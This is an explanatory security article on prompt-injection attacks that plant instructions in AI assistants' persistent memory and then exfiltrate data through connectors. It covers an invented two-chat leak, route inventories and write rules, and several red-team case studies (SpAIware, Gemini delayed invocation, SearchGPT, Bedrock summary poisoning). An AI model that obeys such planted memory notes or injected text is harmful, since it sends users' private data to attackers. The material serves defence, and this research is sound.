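# Isolating persistent memory from external tool connectors in LLM assistants against data exfiltration

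## What memory and connectors do, and how a hidden instruction leaks data

An AI assistant such as ChatGPT or Claude runs a large language model, which is software trained on a very large body of text to continue whatever text it receives. Early assistants started every chat with no record of earlier ones and could only write replies. Current ones keep notes about the user between chats, and they can read and act in the user's email, files and other accounts. These features make assistants more useful, but together they also let a stranger without access to the user's account get private data out of it by leaving instructions where the assistant will read them.

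### Context and tool calls

The model keeps no information from one reply to the next. For each reply, the software gives it one long stretch of text, called the context, and the model works from that and its training. The context contains the developer's standing instructions (the system prompt), the user's messages, the model's earlier replies, and the contents of any file or web page the assistant has opened. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (Dash, Ge and colleagues, 2026) points out that all of this reaches the model as one sequence of tokens, the word fragments that models process, and that nothing in the structure separates instructions from data. The context is lost when the session, a single chat, ends.

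The model also cannot open a file or send an email. Anthropic's *How tool use works* describes how developers get around this. A developer gives the model a list of operations, called tools, and the form that each request must take. To use a tool, the model writes a request in that form. Ordinary software then carries out the request and adds the result to the conversation as text, and the model continues from there. Because every action goes through this software, a rule in it can block an action no matter what the model has written. However, every result enters the model's context, including any text written by strangers.

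### How assistants keep persistent memory

Persistent memory is information that an assistant saves in one session and retrieves in later ones. Because the model reads only its context, the software must save the information during or after one chat and copy some of it into the context of another.

The simplest form of memory is an explicit list. OpenAI's *Dreaming* dates the launch of ChatGPT's version, called saved memories, to April 2024. The model adds an item by calling a tool, usually because the user has asked it to remember something, and the software loads the list into every later chat. In May 2025 the security blog Embrace The Red got ChatGPT to print its system prompt, which contained the list, with one dated line per item recording such things as the user's home city (*How ChatGPT Remembers You*). Users can read the list and delete items.

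In another form of memory, a second model takes the notes. In Mem0, a widely used open-source memory framework, a separate model reduces each turn of the conversation to short facts, reconciles them with the facts already stored, and saves them in a database that software can search by meaning (Das, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, 2026, *Trojan Hippo Bench*). On each new turn, Mem0 adds the ten facts closest to the conversation to the context. ChatGPT has moved in a similar direction. Since 2025 a background process has read past chats and written a summary that it keeps revising, and in June 2026 OpenAI rebuilt the whole memory feature around that process. OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* now calls the old list "legacy" and lists past chats, files in the user's library and content from connected services such as Gmail among memory's sources. Claude likewise generates memory from chats, by default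 on individual plans.

The remaining form of memory is search over past chats. Das and colleagues built a simple version that splits old transcripts into 512-character chunks and adds the eight closest matches to each new message. The software developer Simon Willison, in *9 posts tagged “llm-memory”*, found in September 2025 that Claude had two search tools, which it called visibly, while ChatGPT automatically loaded details of earlier conversations into every chat. Claude now offers search on paid plans alongside its generated memory, so one product can combine several forms.

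Memories on an explicit list are present in every chat. Others are fetched only when they resemble the user's request, but that may be the only time an attacker needs them. In *Hidden in Memory*, Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026) planted false entries and let a separate model choose which memories to retrieve. Across six assistant models, the planted entry was retrieved for 90 to 98% of later requests on a related topic and 3 to 18% of unrelated ones.

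### Connectors

A connector lets the assistant read from or act in an outside service, such as Gmail, Google Drive, Slack or GitHub. OpenAI now calls its connectors apps. A connector gives the model additional tools, which work within the access the user's own account has. OpenAI's *Connected apps in ChatGPT* lists finding a file, looking up a message, and creating or updating information in the service as typical uses. Some users can also set up tasks that start automatically when an email arrives.

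In ChatGPT, information can flow both ways between memory and connectors. According to the same page, an app answering a request may use relevant memories, and ChatGPT may remember information it read through an app unless the app or source forbids this. OpenAI's *Data sharing and privacy for apps in ChatGPT* adds that some app calls and sensitive sources block new memory writes.

### Prompt injection and the three conditions for a leak

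Untrusted content is anything an outsider could have written, such as an email, a web page or a shared file. Prompt injection is text in such content that the model follows as if the user had written it. Willison named it after SQL injection, an older attack in which a database runs a stranger's input as a command. People often confuse prompt injection, where the user is the victim, with jailbreaking, where users persuade a model to break its own rules.

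The weakness arises because the model receives everything in the single run of text described above. *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) explains that models therefore cannot reliably weigh an instruction by where it came from. Putting markers around the outside text gives only limited protection, since an attacker can write markers too. Newer models ignore crude commands more often, but attackers have adapted. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) reports that the most effective real attacks now resemble the scams criminals use on office staff. In 2025, outside researchers showed OpenAI one such attack, an email written to look like routine business correspondence. It worked in half of the test runs in which the user asked ChatGPT to research that day's email. Filters usually miss messages like this, because detecting one is about as hard as detecting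 a lie.

An assistant that obeys a stranger has not yet leaked anything. Exfiltration, the sending of a user's private data to someone who should not have it, takes three conditions, which Willison named the "lethal trifecta":

- the assistant can reach private data;
- it takes in untrusted content;
- it has some way to send information out.

An assistant that can load an image from a web address, or show the user a link to click, can pass data to whoever runs the site. Security engineers use "source" for the tool or input through which untrusted content enters, and "sink" for the tool or feature through which data can leave. Willison advises users never to let all three conditions occur together, since the theft fails if any one is missing.

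Persistent memory makes that advice much harder to follow because it can meet two of the conditions by itself. It stores private data, such as where the user works, what they earn, and what their doctor told them. It also contains untrusted text whenever the assistant has saved something from an outsider's document. If the assistant also has a tool that can send data, the trifecta is complete even in a chat that has opened no outside document, so checking only what the current chat has read is not enough.

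Das and colleagues give a slightly different list of preconditions for attacks through memory: a persistent store, a tool that reads untrusted content, and a tool that transmits data. Their list omits private data because the user supplies it by talking to the assistant. The assistant can also read the untrusted content weeks before it sends the data out.

### A leak in two chats

Take an invented user, Ruth, a self-employed translator. Her assistant has memory switched on and connectors to her file storage and her email.

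On Monday a fraudster posing as a new client shares a file with Ruth, and she asks the assistant to summarise it. The file contains an instruction meant for the assistant, which leads it to call its memory tool and save a note that Ruth likes a copy of her tax figures to go to a certain address, supposedly her bookkeeper's. The assistant also writes an accurate summary, which Ruth reads before closing the chat. Getting an attacker's text into persistent memory in this way is called memory poisoning. Nothing has left her account, so anyone monitoring Monday's traffic for stolen data would find none.

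From Tuesday to Thursday she uses the assistant for translations, and the note does nothing.

On Friday Ruth opens a new chat to ask which expenses she can deduct, and types in her income, her rent and the name of her bank. The software copies her memory into the context. The model finds a planted preference about tax figures among several true facts about her, and calls the email tool to act on that preference. It also answers her question, perhaps very well. Unless the assistant asks before sending, the only trace she could find is a message in her sent folder.

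The data moves from the shared file into Monday's context, then into memory, then into Friday's context, and out through the email connector. Das and colleagues tested this pattern in a simulated email assistant, where a planted entry could still work after 100 harmless sessions. They also list demonstrations against real products, including the ZombieAgent attack on ChatGPT.

The chance that an attack like the one on Ruth succeeds depends on the model and on how the product handles memory. Pulipaka and colleagues used optimised documents to try to plant memory entries that would later change what an assistant does with its tools. When the model managed its own memory through a tool, they succeeded 91.5% of the time against GPT-5.5 and 6.5% against Claude Sonnet 4.6, both current in spring 2026. Entries meant for data theft were among the harder ones to plant. Once an entry was back in the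 context of a related task, it steered the assistant in 60 to 89% of runs, with Claude at 60%. The team also tested the public websites with attacks that had already worked in the laboratory, and 24 of 25 succeeded on each of ChatGPT and Claude. These last figures show that attacks that work in the laboratory tend to work on the product, not that Claude stores nearly everything an attacker wants.

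### Why the stored note is more dangerous than the file

If the file had tried to trigger the email on Monday, the model would have received the instruction as tool output, which developers work hard to make models treat with caution. On Friday the same instruction comes from memory, which the software places in the system prompt among the developer's own instructions. Das and colleagues argue that models trust this part of the context most. The note therefore avoids the defences that guard against tool output, and the model is more likely to follow it because training teaches models to rank the system prompt above everything else. Dash and colleagues add that current systems have no robust way to track where a stored entry came from, so the model treats a stranger's text as its own saved memory.

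An experiment by Dash and colleagues gives some support for this. They ran two open-source agents on the same model. Hermes copies its memory into the system prompt at the start of each session, while OpenClaw looks in memory only when the model calls a search tool. Of the malicious entries that got into the store, 64.7% influenced a later session in Hermes, against 17.4% in OpenClaw. The gap combines two effects, whether an entry reaches the model and how much the model trusts it, and the two agents differ in other ways as well. Someone choosing between the designs will probably care about the combined effect anyway.

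The note can also be worded as an ordinary fact about a customer rather than a command. If it says "Ruth sends her tax figures to her bookkeeper", a model that acts on it appears to be doing its job. Pulipaka and colleagues found that planted entries were most effective when they resembled this sort of useful background. By Friday, the details that might have raised suspicion, the file and its author's name, are no longer in the context.

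Closing a hostile file gets rid of it, but a saved memory can be hard to find and delete. OpenAI warns that deleting a chat does not necessarily delete a saved memory that came from it, and that the memory summary may leave out things ChatGPT can still use. To remove a piece of information fully, Ruth would first have to suspect it was there, then clear it from saved memories, the summary, old chats, library files and connected services.

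### The two separations

The attack works only if the assistant saves the note to memory, later retrieves it, and then follows it by sending out data. Two separations can interrupt this sequence.

One defense keeps untrusted text out of memory. In Ruth's case, once the assistant had opened the client's file on Monday, the software would refuse to save anything to memory. The other defense keeps memory from influencing tools that can send data out, so on Friday a chat that had loaded her memory could not send email on its own.

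An assistant needs both a rule about what may enter memory and a rule that keeps memory away from sinks, the tools that can send data out. The first rule doesn't protect private data already in memory. If Ruth opened a hostile file on Friday, its text could lead the model to email out everything the assistant had stored about her, even if her memory had never been poisoned. The second rule doesn't remove a poisoned note, which can keep skewing the advice Ruth gets and could later cause a leak through a sink that the rule doesn't cover.

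Both separations also block things Ruth would want. Under the Monday rule, the assistant cannot save the deadline from an honest client's brief to memory. Under the Friday rule, it cannot use what it has stored about her when it writes to that client for her.

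## Listing the routes into memory and out to other services

Both separations start with a list of the routes into memory and out to other services. A rule that stops ChatGPT from saving notes from email gives little protection if the same text can reach memory through an uploaded file, and blocking outgoing email does not help much if the assistant can put the same tax figures into a web search. The list has to match the current product, because OpenAI changed several of ChatGPT's routes between June and November 2026.

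### How to draw up the list

OpenAI applies a method called source-sink analysis to ChatGPT. For an assistant without memory, an engineer can list the sources and sinks and check which of them can meet in one chat. Persistent memory adds a stage between the two, so the list needs three groups of entries:

- every way text gets into memory;
- every way stored text reaches the model or a request to a tool;
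- every sink.

Each entry for a route into memory should record who could have written the text, and each entry for a route out should record who receives the data. Both should also record what closes the route. An attacker needs only one open route in and one open route out, so closing nine of ten routes into memory still leaves the attack possible.

Apps need checking action by action. According to OpenAI's *Admin controls, security, and compliance for plugins and apps*, administrators of business workspaces can usually switch an app's read and write actions on or off separately, though some apps lack the setting. Both kinds of action are sinks, because even a read action sends search terms to whoever runs the service. For Gmail that is Google, which already holds the mail, but a custom app could be run by anyone, since OpenAI does not vet these. OpenAI's *App Security Whitepaper* (2026)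 advises organisations to treat any data sent to a custom app as shared externally.

A list that covers only ordinary chats also misses any custom GPTs or agents a company runs. OpenAI's checklist for school administrators includes whether staff can use an app inside a custom GPT or an agent. Workspace Agents, which a company's own staff build for particular jobs, have separate app controls that the builder sets. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, also has its own controls.

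### ChatGPT's routes in autumn 2026

OpenAI's help pages, mostly from October and November 2026, give the following routes for ChatGPT.

| Group | Route | Who is at the other end | What closes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Into memory | ChatGPT saves a detail, on request or on its own | The user, or a stranger whose text the chat has read | A temporary chat, or turning memory off |
| Into memory | Past chats feed the memory summary | Anyone whose text the chats contain | Turning off the use of chat history |
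| Into memory | Files in the user's Library | Whoever wrote the file | Deleting the file |
| Into memory | Content from connected apps | Anyone who can email the user or share a file | A restriction set by the app or source, or disconnecting the app |
| Into project memory | Chats and files in a shared project | Every member of the project | Limiting who can join |
| Into memory | Merging a personal account into a Business workspace | Whoever influenced the personal account | Keeping the accounts apart |
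| Out of memory | The context of a new chat | The model | An unpersonalized temporary chat, or turning memory off |
| Out of memory | Requests to apps | The app's operator | Turning memory off, or disconnecting the app |
| Out of memory | Web search queries | The search service | Turning memory off |
| Sink | App write actions, such as sending an email | Any recipient the model names | Disabling the action |
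| Sink | App read actions, such as a search | The app's operator | Disabling the action or the app |
| Sink | Custom apps, and actions in custom GPTs | Whoever runs the server | Leaving them unconnected |
| Sink | Web searches and links | The search service or the site's owner | Limits that some connected sources set, and OpenAI's checks on links |

Saved memories are the easiest route into memory to monitor. OpenAI's *Your year with ChatGPT* says that ChatGPT tells the user when it saves or updates one. It also says that training discourages the model from remembering sensitive details, such as health, unless asked. That training would not help Ruth, because a note about where her bookkeeper gets mail looks harmless. The newer memory summary is harder to monitor. OpenAI's memory page says the summary is continually updated and doesn't mention notifying the user of each change.

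Connected apps give strangers the widest access, since anyone with the user's address can put text in a Gmail inbox. An arriving email can start a task, so the user may not have to ask about it. OpenAI's page on connected apps also lists new Slack channel messages and activity on GitHub pull requests as triggers. Some apps display a widget, a small interactive panel, which can send the model messages that never appear as turns in the conversation. OpenAI's whitepaper classes these messages as untrusted. Anyone checking a chat for suspicious text by reading the transcript would miss them.

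Shared projects are an easy entry to overlook because they don't require a connector. A project is a folder of chats and files that ChatGPT uses as context, and some plans allow up to 100 collaborators, according to OpenAI's *Projects in ChatGPT*. The owner of a personal project can let any logged-in ChatGPT user with the link join and start chats there. Other members' chats can draw on what they write there. Shared projects cannot read a member's personal memories, which limits what a hostile member could steal. However, apps work inside projects, so a planted instruction might reach a colleague's chat that has Gmail connected. Members also cannot view a list of what the project remembers.

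Another route into memory is an account merge, which combines the memories of a personal account with those of a Business workspace, according to OpenAI's *Memory FAQ (Business Version)*. A company that blocks every route inside its own workspace could still import a poisoned entry from an employee's personal account.

As for the routes out of memory, an app does not get a copy or a feed of the user's memories, according to the whitepaper. It receives only what ChatGPT puts in a particular request, so a badly behaved app cannot browse the store. But the model writes that request, and memory helps it decide both whether to call an app and what to write. In OpenAI's example, when ChatGPT requests a flyer from the design service Canva, it may include the fact that the user runs a dog-walking business. The planted note in Ruth's account worked the same way.

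Search queries can leak small amounts of user data even without an attacker. ChatGPT may add remembered details to a query, such as where the user lives or what they don't eat, and may also use information it has read through an app. Web addresses can also carry user data out when the assistant fetches a page, and OpenAI's safeguards for links aim to prevent this. OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* describes Lockdown Mode, a setting that reduces contact with certain outside systems for workspaces that use it. Ordinary approval settings do not remove any route from the list, because they change when ChatGPT asks for approval, not what an app can access.

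### What OpenAI's pages leave open

In 2025, according to the security company Radware, ChatGPT did not allow connectors and memory to be used in the same chat. Some users ran into a related restriction, discussed in the OpenAI community forum thread *ChatGPT can't create new memories*. Their requests to remember things failed until they turned off Developer Mode, a setting for custom connectors. OpenAI's pages from autumn 2026 describe information flowing both ways between memory and apps, with no general rule against using the two together.

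Some app calls and sources are exceptions that block new memory writes. OpenAI's page on data sharing says some research workflows do too, and its page on Google apps has a similar warning, but neither page identifies the specific exceptions. Gmail as a whole can't be one, because the memory page gives it as an example of what memory draws on, but particular messages or actions might be. A company deciding whether to connect its file storage therefore can't learn from these pages whether a shared document can cause a memory write.

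The pages also leave unclear whether a block applies to one app call or to the rest of the chat, and whether it covers the background process that later reads past chats. The second question probably matters more. Suppose a block had stopped ChatGPT from saving a note while it read the fraudster's file on Monday. Its reply to Ruth, which could repeat the false detail about her bookkeeper, would still be in her chat history. If the background process then used that chat to update her memory summary, the detail would enter her memory by a route listed in a different row of the table.

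OpenAI's help pages also do not establish whether every stored entry carries a permanent record of where it came from, or whether the software checks such a record before a tool runs. In 2024, OpenAI wrote in *Memory and new controls for ChatGPT* that memories "aren't linked to specific conversations". The current product keeps some links. Below a response, ChatGPT may show a Sources list with the past chat, saved memory, file or email that contributed to it, but OpenAI warns that this list may be incomplete. If no permanent record exists, the software cannot apply one rule to what Ruth typed and a stricter one to what a stranger wrote.

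A user can fill in some of these blanks with a harmless made-up fact:

1. Put the fact in a document in the connected service and ask ChatGPT to summarise the document.
2. Close the chat and disconnect the app, so that ChatGPT can't simply read the document again.
3. Ask about the subject in a new chat, once straight away and once a few days later.

If ChatGPT's answer includes the fact, text from that service can reach later chats. If it doesn't, such text may still be able to reach them, because ChatGPT keeps only what it treats as relevant and might have kept a different fact.

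Administrators of eligible Enterprise and Edu workspaces can get better evidence of whether details from memory reach other services. Their compliance logs record each request ChatGPT sent to an app and an identifier for the conversation. A personal detail in the request that appears nowhere in the chat probably came from memory. OpenAI keeps the log files for 30 days and does not add earlier activity, so an organisation has to start exporting them before it needs them.

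### Settings that narrow the routes

Several ChatGPT settings close some of these routes. Each one can also be undone, sometimes by a click that looks unrelated to security.

| Setting | Reads stored memory | Writes to memory | What reopens the route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temporary chat, unpersonalized | No | No | Saving the chat |
| Temporary chat, personalized | Yes | No | Saving the chat |
| Project-only memory | Only the project's own chats and files | Only within the project | Switching the project to default memory |
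| Locked chat | Yes | Only to a memory that locked chats share | Permanently unlocking the chat |
| Memory off | No | No | Turning memory on again |

An unpersonalized temporary chat comes closest to fully separating memory from connectors. According to OpenAI's *Temporary chat in ChatGPT*, it uses no memory, custom instructions or plugins, which are the packages that contain apps. A user can safely ask it about a suspicious uploaded file, but it cannot help with anything in a connected account. The personalized version reads memories and can use plugins, so it protects against new poisoning, but a note planted earlier can still reach a sink. Saving either kind turns it into a regular chat that memory may draw on, and eligible uploaded files may also go to the Library. Saving a temporary chat that contains a hostile file therefore reopens the route into memory.

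Project-only memory suits people who need apps but can do without the rest of their history. Chats in the project cannot use saved memories, and chats inside and outside the project cannot refer to each other, but connected apps keep working. If Ruth had opened her new client's file in such a project, the false preference should have stayed there, and she would have asked Friday's question about her taxes outside the project. This protection depends on her sorting her work correctly, and she would have to choose the setting for each project because ChatGPT has no switch that covers them all.

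The default project setting varies by plan. In Enterprise and Edu workspaces, project chats read the user's saved memories but cannot refer to conversations outside the project. On other plans, including Business, a project with default memory can exchange context with general chats. Keeping client work in a project may therefore give quite different protection on different plans.

Locked chats address a different problem from data exfiltration. Mint's *ChatGPT adds locked chats feature with PIN and Face ID* (2026) dates the announcement to 20 October and describes the feature as aimed at people who share a phone or computer. A locked chat can still use relevant information from regular memory, so a poisoned entry there can affect it. The benefit is that messages sent while the chat is locked stay out of regular memory, though they can go into a memory that NDTV Profit's *ChatGPT Gets Locked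 Chats To Keep Private Conversations Away From Prying Eyes* describes as shared among locked chats only.

Turning memory off stops ChatGPT from saving or using memories for personalization, though OpenAI may still use limited context from earlier chats for safety in rare, high-risk cases. Apps stay connected, so this is the simplest way to use connectors without stored memories. But the old chats remain, and ChatGPT may create new memories from them if the user turns memory on again. If the user turned memory off only while ChatGPT read strangers' email, content from those emails may still reach memory later.

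None of these settings removes what is already stored. Disconnecting an app, like deleting a chat, can leave saved memories in place, and it also leaves the memory summary and any saved files. The option "Don't mention this again" only makes ChatGPT refer to the information less. If Ruth realized that her client's file was hostile and disconnected her file storage, the note about her bookkeeper would still be stored on Friday.

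### The same list for Claude

The same three groups apply to other assistants, but the entries differ. Claude's generated memory and its search over old chats are separate routes out of memory, so blocking one leaves the other open. In Willison's 2025 test, Claude searched old chats through tool calls, whereas ChatGPT loads memory automatically.

How memory reaches the model affects where a rule can act. When the model retrieves old conversations through a search tool, the software can refuse any request, for example because the model has just opened a stranger's email. If memory loads automatically instead, the stored text is in the context before the model does anything, so a rule has to act at the start of the chat or restrict the tools the chat can use afterwards.

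### Keeping the list current

Any list of these routes needs a date because default settings can change. Notebookcheck (2026) reported that from 27 August users could choose between personalized and unpersonalized temporary chats, with unpersonalized as the default. OpenAI's projects page, updated in October, describes personalization as on by default and says ChatGPT remembers the user's choice. Temporary chats that ignored memory by default in August may therefore have begun using it by the autumn.

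Entries on the list can also become obsolete. The June whitepaper describes apps that copy approved company files into a search index in advance, and OpenAI's August page on data sharing still covers them. By November, OpenAI had withdrawn this kind of syncing, according to its administrator page, so a list based on the whitepaper would include a store that no longer exists.

New sinks can appear without anyone in the company choosing them. When an app's maker adds an action, such as sharing a file by link, a workspace set to "Enable all new actions" gets it immediately. "Only enable new read actions" still enables new searches, which send their search terms to the operator. With "Disable new actions", an administrator must review each new action before anyone can use it, and can add it to the list during the review.

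## Restricting what may be written to memory

Users can close several of the routes into memory listed above only by giving up a feature. Developers can instead leave memory on and require every write to meet a condition.

Ordinary software has to enforce the condition for writing to memory. In 2024 and 2025, security researchers planted entries in the memory of ChatGPT, Gemini and an agent built on Amazon's platform. Most of these writes succeeded either because the product relied solely on the model to refuse them or because its safeguard covered only one of the ways to write to memory.

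### Five rules for writes

| Rule | What the software must do | What the user loses |
|---|---|---|
| Typed-only: store only what the user typed | Pass nothing but the user's messages to whatever writes memory | Any memory of the assistant's own advice |
| Session rule: store nothing after the session has read untrusted content | Set a flag when the model calls a tool that reads outside text, and check it before every write | Honest details from any chat that opened an email or file |
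| Length cap: limit the size of each entry | Cut entries off at a set number of characters | The sense of longer notes |
| Screening: inspect each entry | Run a classifier or a second model, and discard what it flags | Harmless entries flagged by mistake |
| Confirmation: ask before saving | Hold the write until the user approves it in a box that the model cannot operate | Time and attention |

Das and colleagues worked out how to build the typed-only rule, the session rule and the length cap for an assistant that reads and sends email. Under the typed-only rule, the software drops everything except the user's messages before any text reaches the store. In a design like Mem0's, the model that extracts facts receives only those messages. In a design that searches old transcripts, the software indexes only the user's side of each chat. The rule excludes the assistant's replies because a reply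 can repeat text from a stranger's email. As a result, the assistant would not remember a training plan it drew up a month earlier.

The session rule applies to the whole chat. The software keeps a list of the tools that can return a stranger's text, and the first call to any of them sets a flag that the model cannot change. The software then ignores requests to save to memory until the chat ends. Nobody has to decide whether a particular email is hostile, so this is probably the easiest of the five to enforce reliably. However, the list of tools must be complete, and every process that writes to memory has to check the flag. In tests by Das and colleagues, the attack succeeded in at most 5% of runs under this rule. They also measured how much useful work the rule prevented. OpenAI's block on memory writes after some app calls looks like a partial version of this rule.

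Das and colleagues set the length cap at 80 characters, less than a fifth of the average length of the successful attack emails they sampled. A planted entry usually needs a condition (the user mentions tax) and an action (send the message somewhere). If the cap splits these into separate entries, the software may later retrieve one without the other. The cap doesn't guarantee protection, though, because both parts can fit in one entry. "Ruth sends her tax figures to her bookkeeper" takes 44 characters, leaving room for an email address.

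Software can screen outside text as it arrives, or screen the finished memory entry just before storing it. It can also ask the user to confirm the entry before storage, which works only if the user sees the exact words. Notifying the user afterward gives much weaker protection. In 2024, ChatGPT displayed a "Memory updated" label after storing an entry, and users had to click the label to read what was stored.

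### Why the user's own words are hard to isolate

Das and colleagues mark the typed-only rule as undefined for one kind of memory, the explicit list. The model writes the text of each save request using everything in its context. When it sends a request to store a sentence about Ruth's bookkeeper, the software receives only that sentence, with no record of whether the content came from Ruth's message or from the client's file.

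The software could require an entry to match something the user typed word for word. That would reject "Ruth is vegetarian" if she had typed "I don't eat meat", and it would store "yes, remember that" without whatever "that" referred to. Alternatively, the software could allow a save only when the user's latest message seems to ask for one, but this doesn't check the content, so the model could still save text from the file.

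A workable version takes the save tool away from the main model and has a second model, which sees only the user's messages, save memories instead. This replaces the explicit list with something like Mem0. The second model also misses a lot, because people often give replies like "the second one, please", which it can't interpret without the assistant's messages.

Even a strict rule that only the user's own words may be saved to memory can mistake other people's text for the user's. If a user pastes a client's email into the chat, the software records it as the user's message. *HackedGPT* (November 2025), by the security company Tenable, reports that a link to ChatGPT's website could carry a prompt, which the site automatically submitted as the user's message when someone clicked the link. A rule that blocks memory writes in a session after the model calls a tool that reads outside content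 would also have missed this, because the model had called no such tool. OpenAI could close this gap by putting the text in the message box and waiting for the user to press send. Pasted text is harder to handle, and developers may have to treat any long pasted passage as untrusted.

### ChatGPT in 2024: the refusal came from the model

In May 2024, a month after the launch of saved memories, the security researcher Johann Rehberger reported to OpenAI that outsiders could write to them. Embrace The Red's *ChatGPT* describes three routes he tried. A Google Doc brought into the chat through a connector caused ChatGPT to save a separate memory for each item on the document's list. Text in an uploaded image also produced memories. A web page did not at first, because ChatGPT read it but declined to call the memory tool.

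Rehberger initially thought this was a software control that disabled certain tools once outside text entered a chat. Further testing ruled that out, because when the page paired its request with a harmless one, ChatGPT sometimes carried out both, which it could not have done with the tool disabled. His follow-up, Embrace The Red's *Automatic Tool Invocation when Browsing with ChatGPT*, reports that web pages could by then use unsophisticated wording to add memories or delete all of them, and that both worked close to 100% of the time.

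OpenAI closed Rehberger's report as a "model safety issue", not a security vulnerability. Rehberger objected that the flaw damaged the integrity of everything stored in the user's profile and asked for an enforced control. His objection seems right. Better training can make the model refuse more often, but an attacker can keep rewording a page until some version works, and no one can tell in advance when the model will fail to refuse.

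If enforced in software, the session rule would have stopped the attacks through the document, the image and the web page. To do so, it would have had to treat an uploaded image as untrusted content, even though the user supplied it, and cover deletions as well as new entries. The length cap would have done little, because short false facts fit under it. Rehberger suggested limiting how many entries one request can add, after he created dozens in a single attempt. A hostile file later also planted ZombieAgent's rules in ChatGPT's memory.

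### SpAIware: closing the way out and leaving the way in

Rehberger's early demonstrations planted misinformation. Embrace The Red's *Spyware Injection Into Your ChatGPT's Long-Term Memory (SpAIware)* describes how he used the same weakness to leak data continuously. A hostile page stored an instruction in memory, and from then on ChatGPT's macOS app sent the attacker what the user typed and what ChatGPT answered, in that chat and in every new one. The app sent the data by putting it in the address of an image, which could be invisible, and trying to load that image.

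The exfiltration route was already well known. Rehberger had reported it in April 2023, and in December 2023 OpenAI introduced a check on whether links and images were safe to display. The check ran in the user's app, at first only in the web version. The iOS app remained exposed, and the macOS and Android apps released in 2024 had the same vulnerability. Rehberger sent OpenAI the complete attack in June 2024, and the company fixed the macOS app in September.

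The fix stopped the app from sending data through images, but it did not restrict writes to memory. Rehberger noted at the time that a website or document could still make ChatGPT store arbitrary content. Updating the app also did not remove the malicious instruction from memories that already held it, so the instruction could work again if someone found another way to send data out. The session rule would have stopped the attack before anything reached memory, regardless of how the app could send data out.

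### Gemini: a block that lasted one turn

Google seems to have taken the problem more seriously from the start. In late 2023 Rehberger tested Bard, the assistant that Google later renamed Gemini, and found that once a hostile email or image was in the chat, it would still look up flights, hotels or videos but would not open the user's email and documents. Embrace The Red's *Google Gemini* explains that the restriction covered only the turn in which the outside text arrived. Rehberger wrote an email that asked for the forbidden action at the user's next request, and on the next turn Gemini searched his Google Drive and printed a document.

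The same gap made it possible to plant false facts in Gemini's memory. In Embrace The Red's *Hacking Gemini's Memory with Prompt Injection and Delayed Tool Invocation* (2025), a user asks for a summary of an uploaded document. Hidden text in the document makes Gemini end the summary with an instruction to save certain false facts if the user gives an ordinary answer, and with a friendly question that invites one. When the user answers, Gemini saves the facts as if the user had asked it to. Google rated the attack's likelihood and impact as low. It did show users a notice when Gemini saved something, with a link to the stored information.

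Dash and colleagues later measured how much the delay helps an attacker. On the open-source agent OpenClaw, direct commands to save something got into memory in 18.3% of cases, compared with 67.9% for commands that took effect only after the user agreed to something. On Hermes, the figures were 42.7% and 76.0%.

A flag that stays set for the whole chat defeats the delayed attack, because the user's answer does not clear it. A typed-only rule with a separate extraction model would also have stopped it, since that model would have received only the request for a summary and a one-word answer. Confirmation is less certain to work, because someone who has just said yes to a friendly question may well click yes again. The box would therefore need to show the text to be saved and mention that the chat had opened a document.

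### A browsing model that could not see memory

OpenAI had ChatGPT hand web pages to a second model, SearchGPT, which read them without access to the user's memories. Tenable confirmed this separation by storing a preference for emojis in memory. ChatGPT followed the preference, but SearchGPT did not.

The separation stopped a hostile page from reading memory directly, but SearchGPT's answer still went into ChatGPT's context. Tenable's *OpenAI ChatGPT “Command Memories” Injection via SearchGPT* describes how an instruction in a blog's comments could lead SearchGPT to include another instruction, addressed to ChatGPT, in its answer. ChatGPT then read that instruction in its own conversation and followed it, in some cases by saving a memory. The saved memory could make every later reply leak private data. A display bug also let an attacker hide the instruction from the user but not from the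 model.

Tenable sent OpenAI a full report on 30 December 2024 and asked for updates six times by 16 March 2025. Its advisory lists the flaw as unpatched. By November 2025, OpenAI had fixed some of the seven problems Tenable had found, as SecurityWeek's *Researchers Hack ChatGPT Memories and Web Search Features* also reported. Several of the others still worked against GPT-5, then the newest model, although Tenable demonstrated the memory attack only on GPT-4o.

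A developer who isolates the reading of web pages in this way still has to treat the second model's output as untrusted. The session rule would have worked here if ChatGPT's request to open a page had set the flag, but it would have failed if the software had treated the second model's answer as ChatGPT's own words. The isolation would protect memory better if the second model could return only a date or a choice from a fixed list, for example, but a summary has to be free text.

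### Poisoning the automatic summary

All of these attacks got the model to call a save tool. *When AI Remembers Too Much* (October 2025) describes how Unit 42, the threat research group of Palo Alto Networks, poisoned an agent's memory without a call to a save tool. The agent was a travel assistant built with the default instructions on Amazon Bedrock Agents, a service for building agents. When a session ends or times out, the service has a model summarize the whole conversation. The service can keep the summary for up to a year, and it adds the summary to the agent's system instructions in later sessions.

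The summarising model reads the whole conversation, including tool results such as the text of any web page the agent opened. Unit 42 put hidden text on a page about national parks, written for the summarising model and not for the agent. The text imitated the markers that separate the conversation from Amazon's instructions, so part of the page looked like an instruction. The user asked about the page and got a normal answer, but the summary carried the attacker's instructions into memory. When the user came back days later to book a trip, the agent made the booking and also sent the booking details to the attacker's server.

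A check on a save tool would not have stopped this attack, because no save tool was called. Asking the user to confirm would also have been awkward, since the write happens after the user has left. The typed-only rule is hard to enforce when the model does the saving, but it is easy here because the software assembles the summarising model's input. It can leave out the tool results, which were the only part the attacker controlled in Unit 42's demonstration. A developer should leave out the assistant's replies too, because an attacker could otherwise put the instruction in a reply, as Rehberger did with Gemini. The session rule would also work, by skipping the summary of any chat that had opened a web page.

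Amazon told Unit 42 that the prompt-attack filter in its Guardrails feature provides effective protection. Unit 42 had left the filter off, so its demonstration did not test it. Dash and colleagues tested the general method on agents that condense long conversations into memory. They repeated a false claim in several forms to make it seem important, and it reached memory in 45.1% of cases on OpenClaw and 85.2% on Hermes.

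### A forged request that bypassed the model

*ChatGPT Tainted Memories* (Paz, 2025), a post from the security company LayerX, describes an attack that writes to ChatGPT's memory without prompt injection. It exploits an old weakness of websites, in which a browser sometimes attaches a user's login details to a request triggered by a page on another site. A user logged in to ChatGPT clicks a malicious link, and the page it opens sends ChatGPT a request that adds hidden instructions to memory. ChatGPT accepts the request as the user's own. The planted entry is then active on every device where the user logs in to that account.

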